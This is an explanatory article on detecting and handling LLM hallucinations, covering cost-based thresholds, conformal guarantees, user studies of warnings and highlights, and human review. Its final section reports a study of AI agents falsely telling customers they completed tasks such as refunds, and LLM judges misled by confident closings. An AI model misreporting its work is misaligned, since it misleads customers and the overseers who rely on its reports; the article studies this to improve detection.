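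Rewriting an answer can correct an arithmetic error, but it can't supply a fact that the model lacks. Repeated attempts also give hallucinations more chances to get past the detector. Suppose the model hallucinates every time it answers a certain question, and the detector has an independent 80% chance of catching each attempt. The chance that a hallucination gets through is 20% with one attempt, 1 − 0.8² = 36% with two, and 67% with five, and it approaches 100% if the service keeps trying until an answer passes.

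One retry can still be a good compromise because it recovers most of the sound answers that were flagged. If false alarms are independent too, only 1% of sound answers are flagged twice. After a second flag, the service should withhold the answer or pass it to a person instead of trying again.

Fetching evidence before the retry can supply the missing fact, but it has the same weaknesses as external verification, such as missing or outdated sources. The service should also check the new answer against the evidence, because the model may not use it.

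Marking the doubtful part of an answer leaves users to decide whether to trust it, though they often asked because they didn't know the answer. A human reviewer may know more, but can read only a limited number of answers a day.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose a sound answer that the service flags costs it C_false, and a hallucination that it lets through costs C_miss. If an answer has probability p of being hallucinated, flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_false on average, and letting it through costs p × C_miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

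p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which is the same as

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss).

If missing a hallucination and withholding a sound answer are equally harmful, the service should flag answers that are more likely than not to be hallucinated. For a medical service that gives drug doses, the company might decide that a miss is 19 times as harmful as withholding a sound answer. The service should then flag any answer whose probability of being hallucinated is above 1 ÷ (1 + 19) = 5%. For casual film recommendations, a miss does little harm, while frequently withholding answers drives people away. If the company gives withholding a sound answer a weight of 3 and a miss a weight of 2, the cutoff is 3 ÷ (3 + 2) = 60%.

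The table applies these costs to the 100 graded answers from the beginning, of which 20 were hallucinated.

| Flag answers that score | Hallucinations missed | False alarms | Cost to the medical service | Cost to the film service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 0 | 80 | 80 | 240 |
| 0.3 or more | 1 | 32 | 51 | 98 |
| 0.6 or more | 4 | 8 | 84 | 32 |
| 0.9 or more | 10 | 2 | 192 | 26 |
| (Flag nothing) | 20 | 0 | 380 | 40 |

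The medical service does best with a threshold of 0.3 and the film service with 0.9. The formula gives the same thresholds. Of the answers with a score of 0.3, 11% were hallucinated, which is above the medical service's limit of 5%. Only the answers with a score of 0.9 were hallucinated more often than the film service's limit of 60%.

The formula requires calibrated probabilities. This detector overstates the risk, since its lowest score is 0.1 but only 2% of the answers with that score were hallucinated. If the medical service compared the raw scores with its 5% cutoff, it would flag every answer and pay 80 instead of 51. The cost estimates, however, can be rough. If a miss cost half as much as the medical company thought, the cutoff would rise to 9.5%, and the service would still flag the same answers.

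The cutoff also depends on what the service does after a flag. A retry has little downside, so it makes sense at a lower risk than withholding does. If the service only adds a warning, and the warning prevents 70% of the harm, flagging avoids only 0.7 × C_miss. The medical cutoff then rises from 5% to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.7 × 19), or 7%.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A company that can't put a price on a wrong drug dose may prefer to promise that it will catch, say, at least 90% of hallucinations. Conformal methods choose a threshold that keeps such a promise. The common version, split conformal prediction, sets the threshold using a calibration set of graded answers that were not used to build the detector. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) explains that the guarantee holds for any model and needs no assumption about how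 the scores are distributed.

When the scores of the 20 hallucinated answers in the example are sorted from lowest to highest, there are 21 positions where a new score could fall: below all 20, between any two neighbours, or above all of them. If a new hallucinated answer comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to fall into any of these positions. Two of them are below the second-lowest score, which is 0.3 in the example, so a threshold set there misses a new hallucination with a probability of at most 2 ÷ 21, or 9.5%. More generally, a threshold at the k-th lowest of n scores misses a new hallucination with a probability of at most k ÷ (n + 1).

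The guarantee covers only recall. A threshold of 0.3 also flags 40% of the sound answers, and a worse detector would have to flag even more to achieve the same recall. The guarantee also holds only on average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. With just 20 hallucinated examples, there is about a 7% chance that the threshold will miss more than a fifth of future hallucinations.

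Users care about how many of the answers they see are wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention* therefore aims to control the error rate among the answers a service shows. Another approach keeps the answer but makes it less precise. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes a method by Mohri and Hashimoto that considers increasingly vague versions of a claim and picks the most specific one that meets the guarantee. For example, "the museum opened in 1987" might become "the museum opened in the 1980s".

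All these guarantees assume that new questions resemble the calibration set. Suppose an airline calibrates its detector in a quiet month, and then a strike brings thousands of questions about rules that changed overnight. If the hallucination rate doubles from 5% to 10% while the detector's recall stays at 80%, a guarantee about recall still holds, but the error rate among the answers that customers see doubles from 1.2% to 2.4%. If the new hallucinations are harder to detect, the recall guarantee fails as well.

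*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested hallucination detection while the mix of questions changed. With the standard method, recall stayed roughly on target but varied more than with a version that adapts to the mix. A standard threshold could be too loose for one mix and too strict for another. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies a harsher change, in which a stream of 30,000 questions switches from one question set to another. *Entropy Alone* also sets its threshold on held-out answers but claims no guarantee, partly because the questions may change. A company that uses a conformal threshold should recalibrate it whenever its traffic or model changes.

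### How many users the service still misleads

Suppose 5% of answers are hallucinated and users believe 80% of those. Without a detector, 5% × 80% = 4% of answers mislead someone. If a detector catches 80% of the hallucinations and the service withholds them, the hallucinations that reach users fall to 1% of all answers, and 0.8% mislead someone.

If the service instead shows flagged answers with a warning, the number of users misled depends on how many ignore it. Suppose 30% of users ignore the warning and believe the answer anyway. Flagged hallucinations make up 4% of all answers, so they mislead users in 4% × 30% = 1.2% of cases. The hallucinations that the detector missed mislead users in another 0.8%, so users are misled in 2.0% of cases overall.

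The table also shows how many sound answers fail to help when the false-alarm rate is 10%. For warnings, these are the sound answers that users would have believed without the warning. The retry row uses the earlier assumption that the model hallucinates on the same questions each time.

| Response to a flag | Answers that mislead | Sound answers lost, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 0% |
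| Withhold | 0.8% | 9.5% |
| Retry once, then withhold | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Warning that 30% of users ignore | 2.0% | 4.8% |

In general, the share of answers that mislead is

base rate × [(1 − recall) × belief in unmarked answers + recall × belief in marked answers].

Withholding a flagged answer sets the last term to zero, so it reduces the number of misled users by a fraction equal to the detector's recall, however trusting they are. A warning reduces that number only to the extent that it changes what users believe.

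The 80% is an assumption, and measured rates vary. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment on medical questions in which people who saw no uncertainty information accepted about 52% of wrong answers and 83% of right ones. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reports that community health workers accepted 61.7% of a chatbot's wrong answers in ambiguous cases. They accepted all the wrong answers from a version that presented itself as a friend, but 7.1% from one that appealed to authority. At a belief rate of 52%, 2.6% of answers would mislead users without a detector, and 0.5% would if flagged answers were withheld.

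### Whether warnings and labels change what people believe

Experiments give little reason to expect a general warning to persuade 70% of users to reject a false answer. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed user studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one randomised trial, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how closely medical students followed the chatbot's diagnostic advice. In another study, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

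*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found a similar gap among 2,610 people. The two most explicit labels lowered trust in a flattering AI system by up to 0.18 standard deviations, but had limited effect on whether people followed its advice. The labels warned about flattery rather than false facts, but the result suggests that a company can't tell whether a warning works by asking users if they have become more cautious.

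Labels that apply to a particular answer could do better, because they tell users which answers to doubt. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 US adults one chatbot answer each, about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. Half the versions were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers with a high-confidence indicator at 3.77 and those with a low-confidence one at 3.62.

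That gap was about as large as the one between right and wrong answers, and the indicator affected belief in both about equally. The researchers assigned high and low confidence regardless of whether the answer was correct, so the experiment measures how strongly people react to the indicator, not how well an accurate detector would guide them. The reaction was weak. If belief follows a bell curve, a shift of this size would lower an 80% belief rate to about 75%. With the detector above, the share of answers that mislead users would fall only from 4.0% to 3.8%.

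Part of the problem is that people interpret confidence scores differently. In eight interviews before the experiment, Warren and colleagues found that some participants read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others read it as the share of the answer that was right. Even people who interpret the number correctly may not make better decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but didn't make their decisions more accurate, because they couldn't tell which of several answers with the same score were wrong.

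### Highlighting doubtful passages

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured separately how people responded to good and bad advice. They asked 400 people to answer two difficult reasoning questions from law school admission tests and to count the beans or sweets in photographs of two jars. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The table shows how often people adopted the advice on the reasoning questions when it differed from their first answer.

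| Form of the advice | Good advice adopted | Bad advice adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting reduced the use of bad advice by 18 percentage points and the use of good advice by 14, though the second drop could be due to chance. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. On these questions, the reminder gave the best balance between rejecting bad advice and using good advice, even though general warnings have a weak record. Nothing significantly improved that balance on the counting task. Bo and colleagues doubt that the reminder's effect would last, since people learn to ignore a message they see every time.

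Half the advice in that experiment was bad, which made general caution more useful than it would be in most services. Suppose the same effects held for 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 50 were bad. Highlighting all 1,000 would make people reject about nine more bad pieces and 133 more good ones. Highlighting only those flagged by a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate would make people reject about seven more bad pieces and 13 more good ones. People would lose far less good advice this way, but they would still be turned away from more good advice than bad.

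Highlights can make people more trusting. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight medical questions each, along with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could click on links and search the web. When the interface coloured individual words by uncertainty, agreement with the model rose from 67% to 73%. It rose for both right and wrong answers. A diagram that rated each step of the model's reasoning did not change agreement, but people clicked a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%. One participant saw no need to check because the tool seemed to summarise everything important. None of the displays made people's final answers more accurate.

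Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found the opposite effect on trust in an experiment with 4,927 US adults. Colouring uncertain passages made people trust an AI search answer less, even when the interface also coloured the passages the model was confident about. The two studies differ in their questions and in what they measured. One recorded people's final answers, and the other asked how much they trusted a text. A company cannot assume from either study that highlights will lower belief only where the answer is wrong.

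In *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), participants preferred answers in which colours showed how factual each phrase was, and found them easier to check. That doesn't establish that they caught more errors. Blanchard and colleagues mention a search experiment in which people were more satisfied with an AI tool even when it led them to worse decisions.

### Hiding the doubtful part

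If people make poor use of a marked error, the service can remove it instead. Do and Geyer (2025) tested this in *Hide or Highlight* with 148 IBM employees. The employees read biographies written by ChatGPT, then judged whether a statement about the person was true. They could check the person's Wikipedia page. On average, 43% of the facts in the original biographies were wrong.

| Treatment of the false facts | Statements judged correctly |
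|---|---|
| Left unmarked | 78% |
| Highlighted | 66% |
| Removed, with "[..]" in their place | 86% |
| Replaced with something vaguer but true | 90% |

Both ways of hiding errors did significantly better than highlighting them, but not significantly better than leaving the text unchanged. People also trusted the edited biographies more and did not rate them significantly less complete. Readers who saw highlights opened the Wikipedia page least often, in 37% of tasks compared with 58% for the plain text. That difference could be due to chance, but it is similar to the drop in link clicks that Villavicencio and colleagues observed.

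These are best-case results, because human annotators had identified the false facts and the researchers corrected the edited text by hand. A biography had 34 facts on average, about 15 of them wrong. A detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate would remove about 12 of the false facts and two of the true ones. Readers would then see about three false facts instead of 15, but in a text they trust more. Do and Geyer leave open how well people would judge a text edited by an imperfect detector.

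### Whether unmarked answers gain trust they don't deserve

When a service marks some answers as doubtful, users may assume that it has checked the rest. Researchers who study misinformation labels call this the implied truth effect, according to a review of earlier work in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025). The same review cites an experiment in which measures against misinformation reduced belief in false information but also made people more suspicious of authentic information.

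These findings come from news and social media, but one person Warren and colleagues interviewed reasoned the same way about chatbots. The participant took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". *HALT* (2026), a paper on a detector, warns that users tend to over-trust automated quality signals and may take a low score as a guarantee.

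If belief in unmarked hallucinations rose from 80% to 90%, the hallucinations that the detector missed, which make up 1% of all answers, would mislead users in 0.9% of all answers instead of 0.8%. This increase is small compared with the benefit of withholding flagged answers or of adding a warning that most people heed. But if belief in marked hallucinations fell only to 75%, as the reaction to the confidence indicators suggests, users would be misled by a total of 3.9% of answers, hardly better than with no detector. Most unmarked answers are sound, and higher trust in those would help users. A company can still avoid encouraging false confidence by not labelling an answer "verified" just because no detector flagged it.

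Links to sources can also make users trust an answer more than they should. Li and Aral found that references raised trust equally whether they were valid or hallucinated. But Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and others in which sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. Both findings can be true if links help users who open them spot errors but only reassure the rest. A service that adds links after fetching evidence should therefore check that they work and support the answer.

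*HoT* (2025) raises a similar concern that highlights linking an answer to its supporting facts may persuade users to accept wrong answers. In a test of a possible remedy, a judge model gave low confidence to 13.8% of the highlights in wrong answers and 6.0% of those in right ones. It gave high confidence to 73.0% and 79.2% respectively, so displaying its ratings would probably reassure many readers of wrong answers.

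Nearly all these experiments took place outside real services, and Blanchard and colleagues note that field studies are rare. Participants who know they are judging an answer may pay more attention to a warning than a customer trying to rebook a flight would.

### How much people can review

Sending flagged answers to staff avoids relying on users' judgement, but it takes time. Advani (June 2026) measured this trade-off in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, which studied AI agents that wrongly tell customers they have completed a task. For example, an agent may report that it has processed a refund when the company's database has no record of one. Advani examined 9,876 simulated conversations with airlines, shops and a telecom company. The agents, built on eight families of models, failed 1,730 times and claimed success in 616 of those cases.

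A simple classifier learned to give these conversations high scores based on word patterns. The table shows what reviewers would find in 10,000 conversations if 700 contained a false claim of success, about the rate in Advani's comparison of false and real successes. The counts come from the published recall and precision.

| Share flagged | Conversations to review | False claims found | False claims missed | Precision |
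|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 360 | 340 | 72% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 50% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 620 | 80 | 31% |

At a 10% flag rate, half the flagged conversations are false alarms. If a reviewer can check ten an hour, the team needs 100 hours to find 500 false claims. Doubling the flag rate to 20% adds another 100 hours and finds only about 120 more false claims, or one in roughly every eight additional conversations reviewed. That is worthwhile only if catching a false claim is worth more than about eight reviews.

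A language model as judge would make worse use of the same time. At a 10% flag rate, the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 13% of the false claims, while the classifier found 72%. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished the job. Combining the judge's score with the classifier's raised the AUROC from 0.834 to 0.855, a modest gain given that a judge call takes about four seconds.

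The classifier would also need some training in each new business. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on shop conversations, or the reverse, the AUROC was at most about 0.70. It rose to between 0.79 and 0.83 with 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind. The main results come from simulations, and most of the labels came from matching fixed word patterns, although these labels matched human judgement in 91.5% of 200 checked cases. Real customers may also dispute a false claim before any reviewer sees it.

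Advani describes the detector as a way to decide what people should read first, not as a monitor that can act alone. Where the stakes are high, Advani recommends checking the agent's claim against the database. A program can look up whether a refund exists, which leaves reviewers more time for answers that can't be checked against a record.

Reviewers also make mistakes on flagged answers. Suppose they recognised 61% of the hallucinations sent to them, about the accuracy of the unaided specialists in the DeepFact study. If the detector flagged 80% of hallucinations, the checks would stop 0.80 × 0.61 = 49% of them. At a 5% base rate, about 2% of answers would still mislead users, roughly the same as with a warning that 30% of users ignored. The specialists did much better after seeing the checkers' reasons, so a company should give its reviewers the evidence behind a flag as well as the score.
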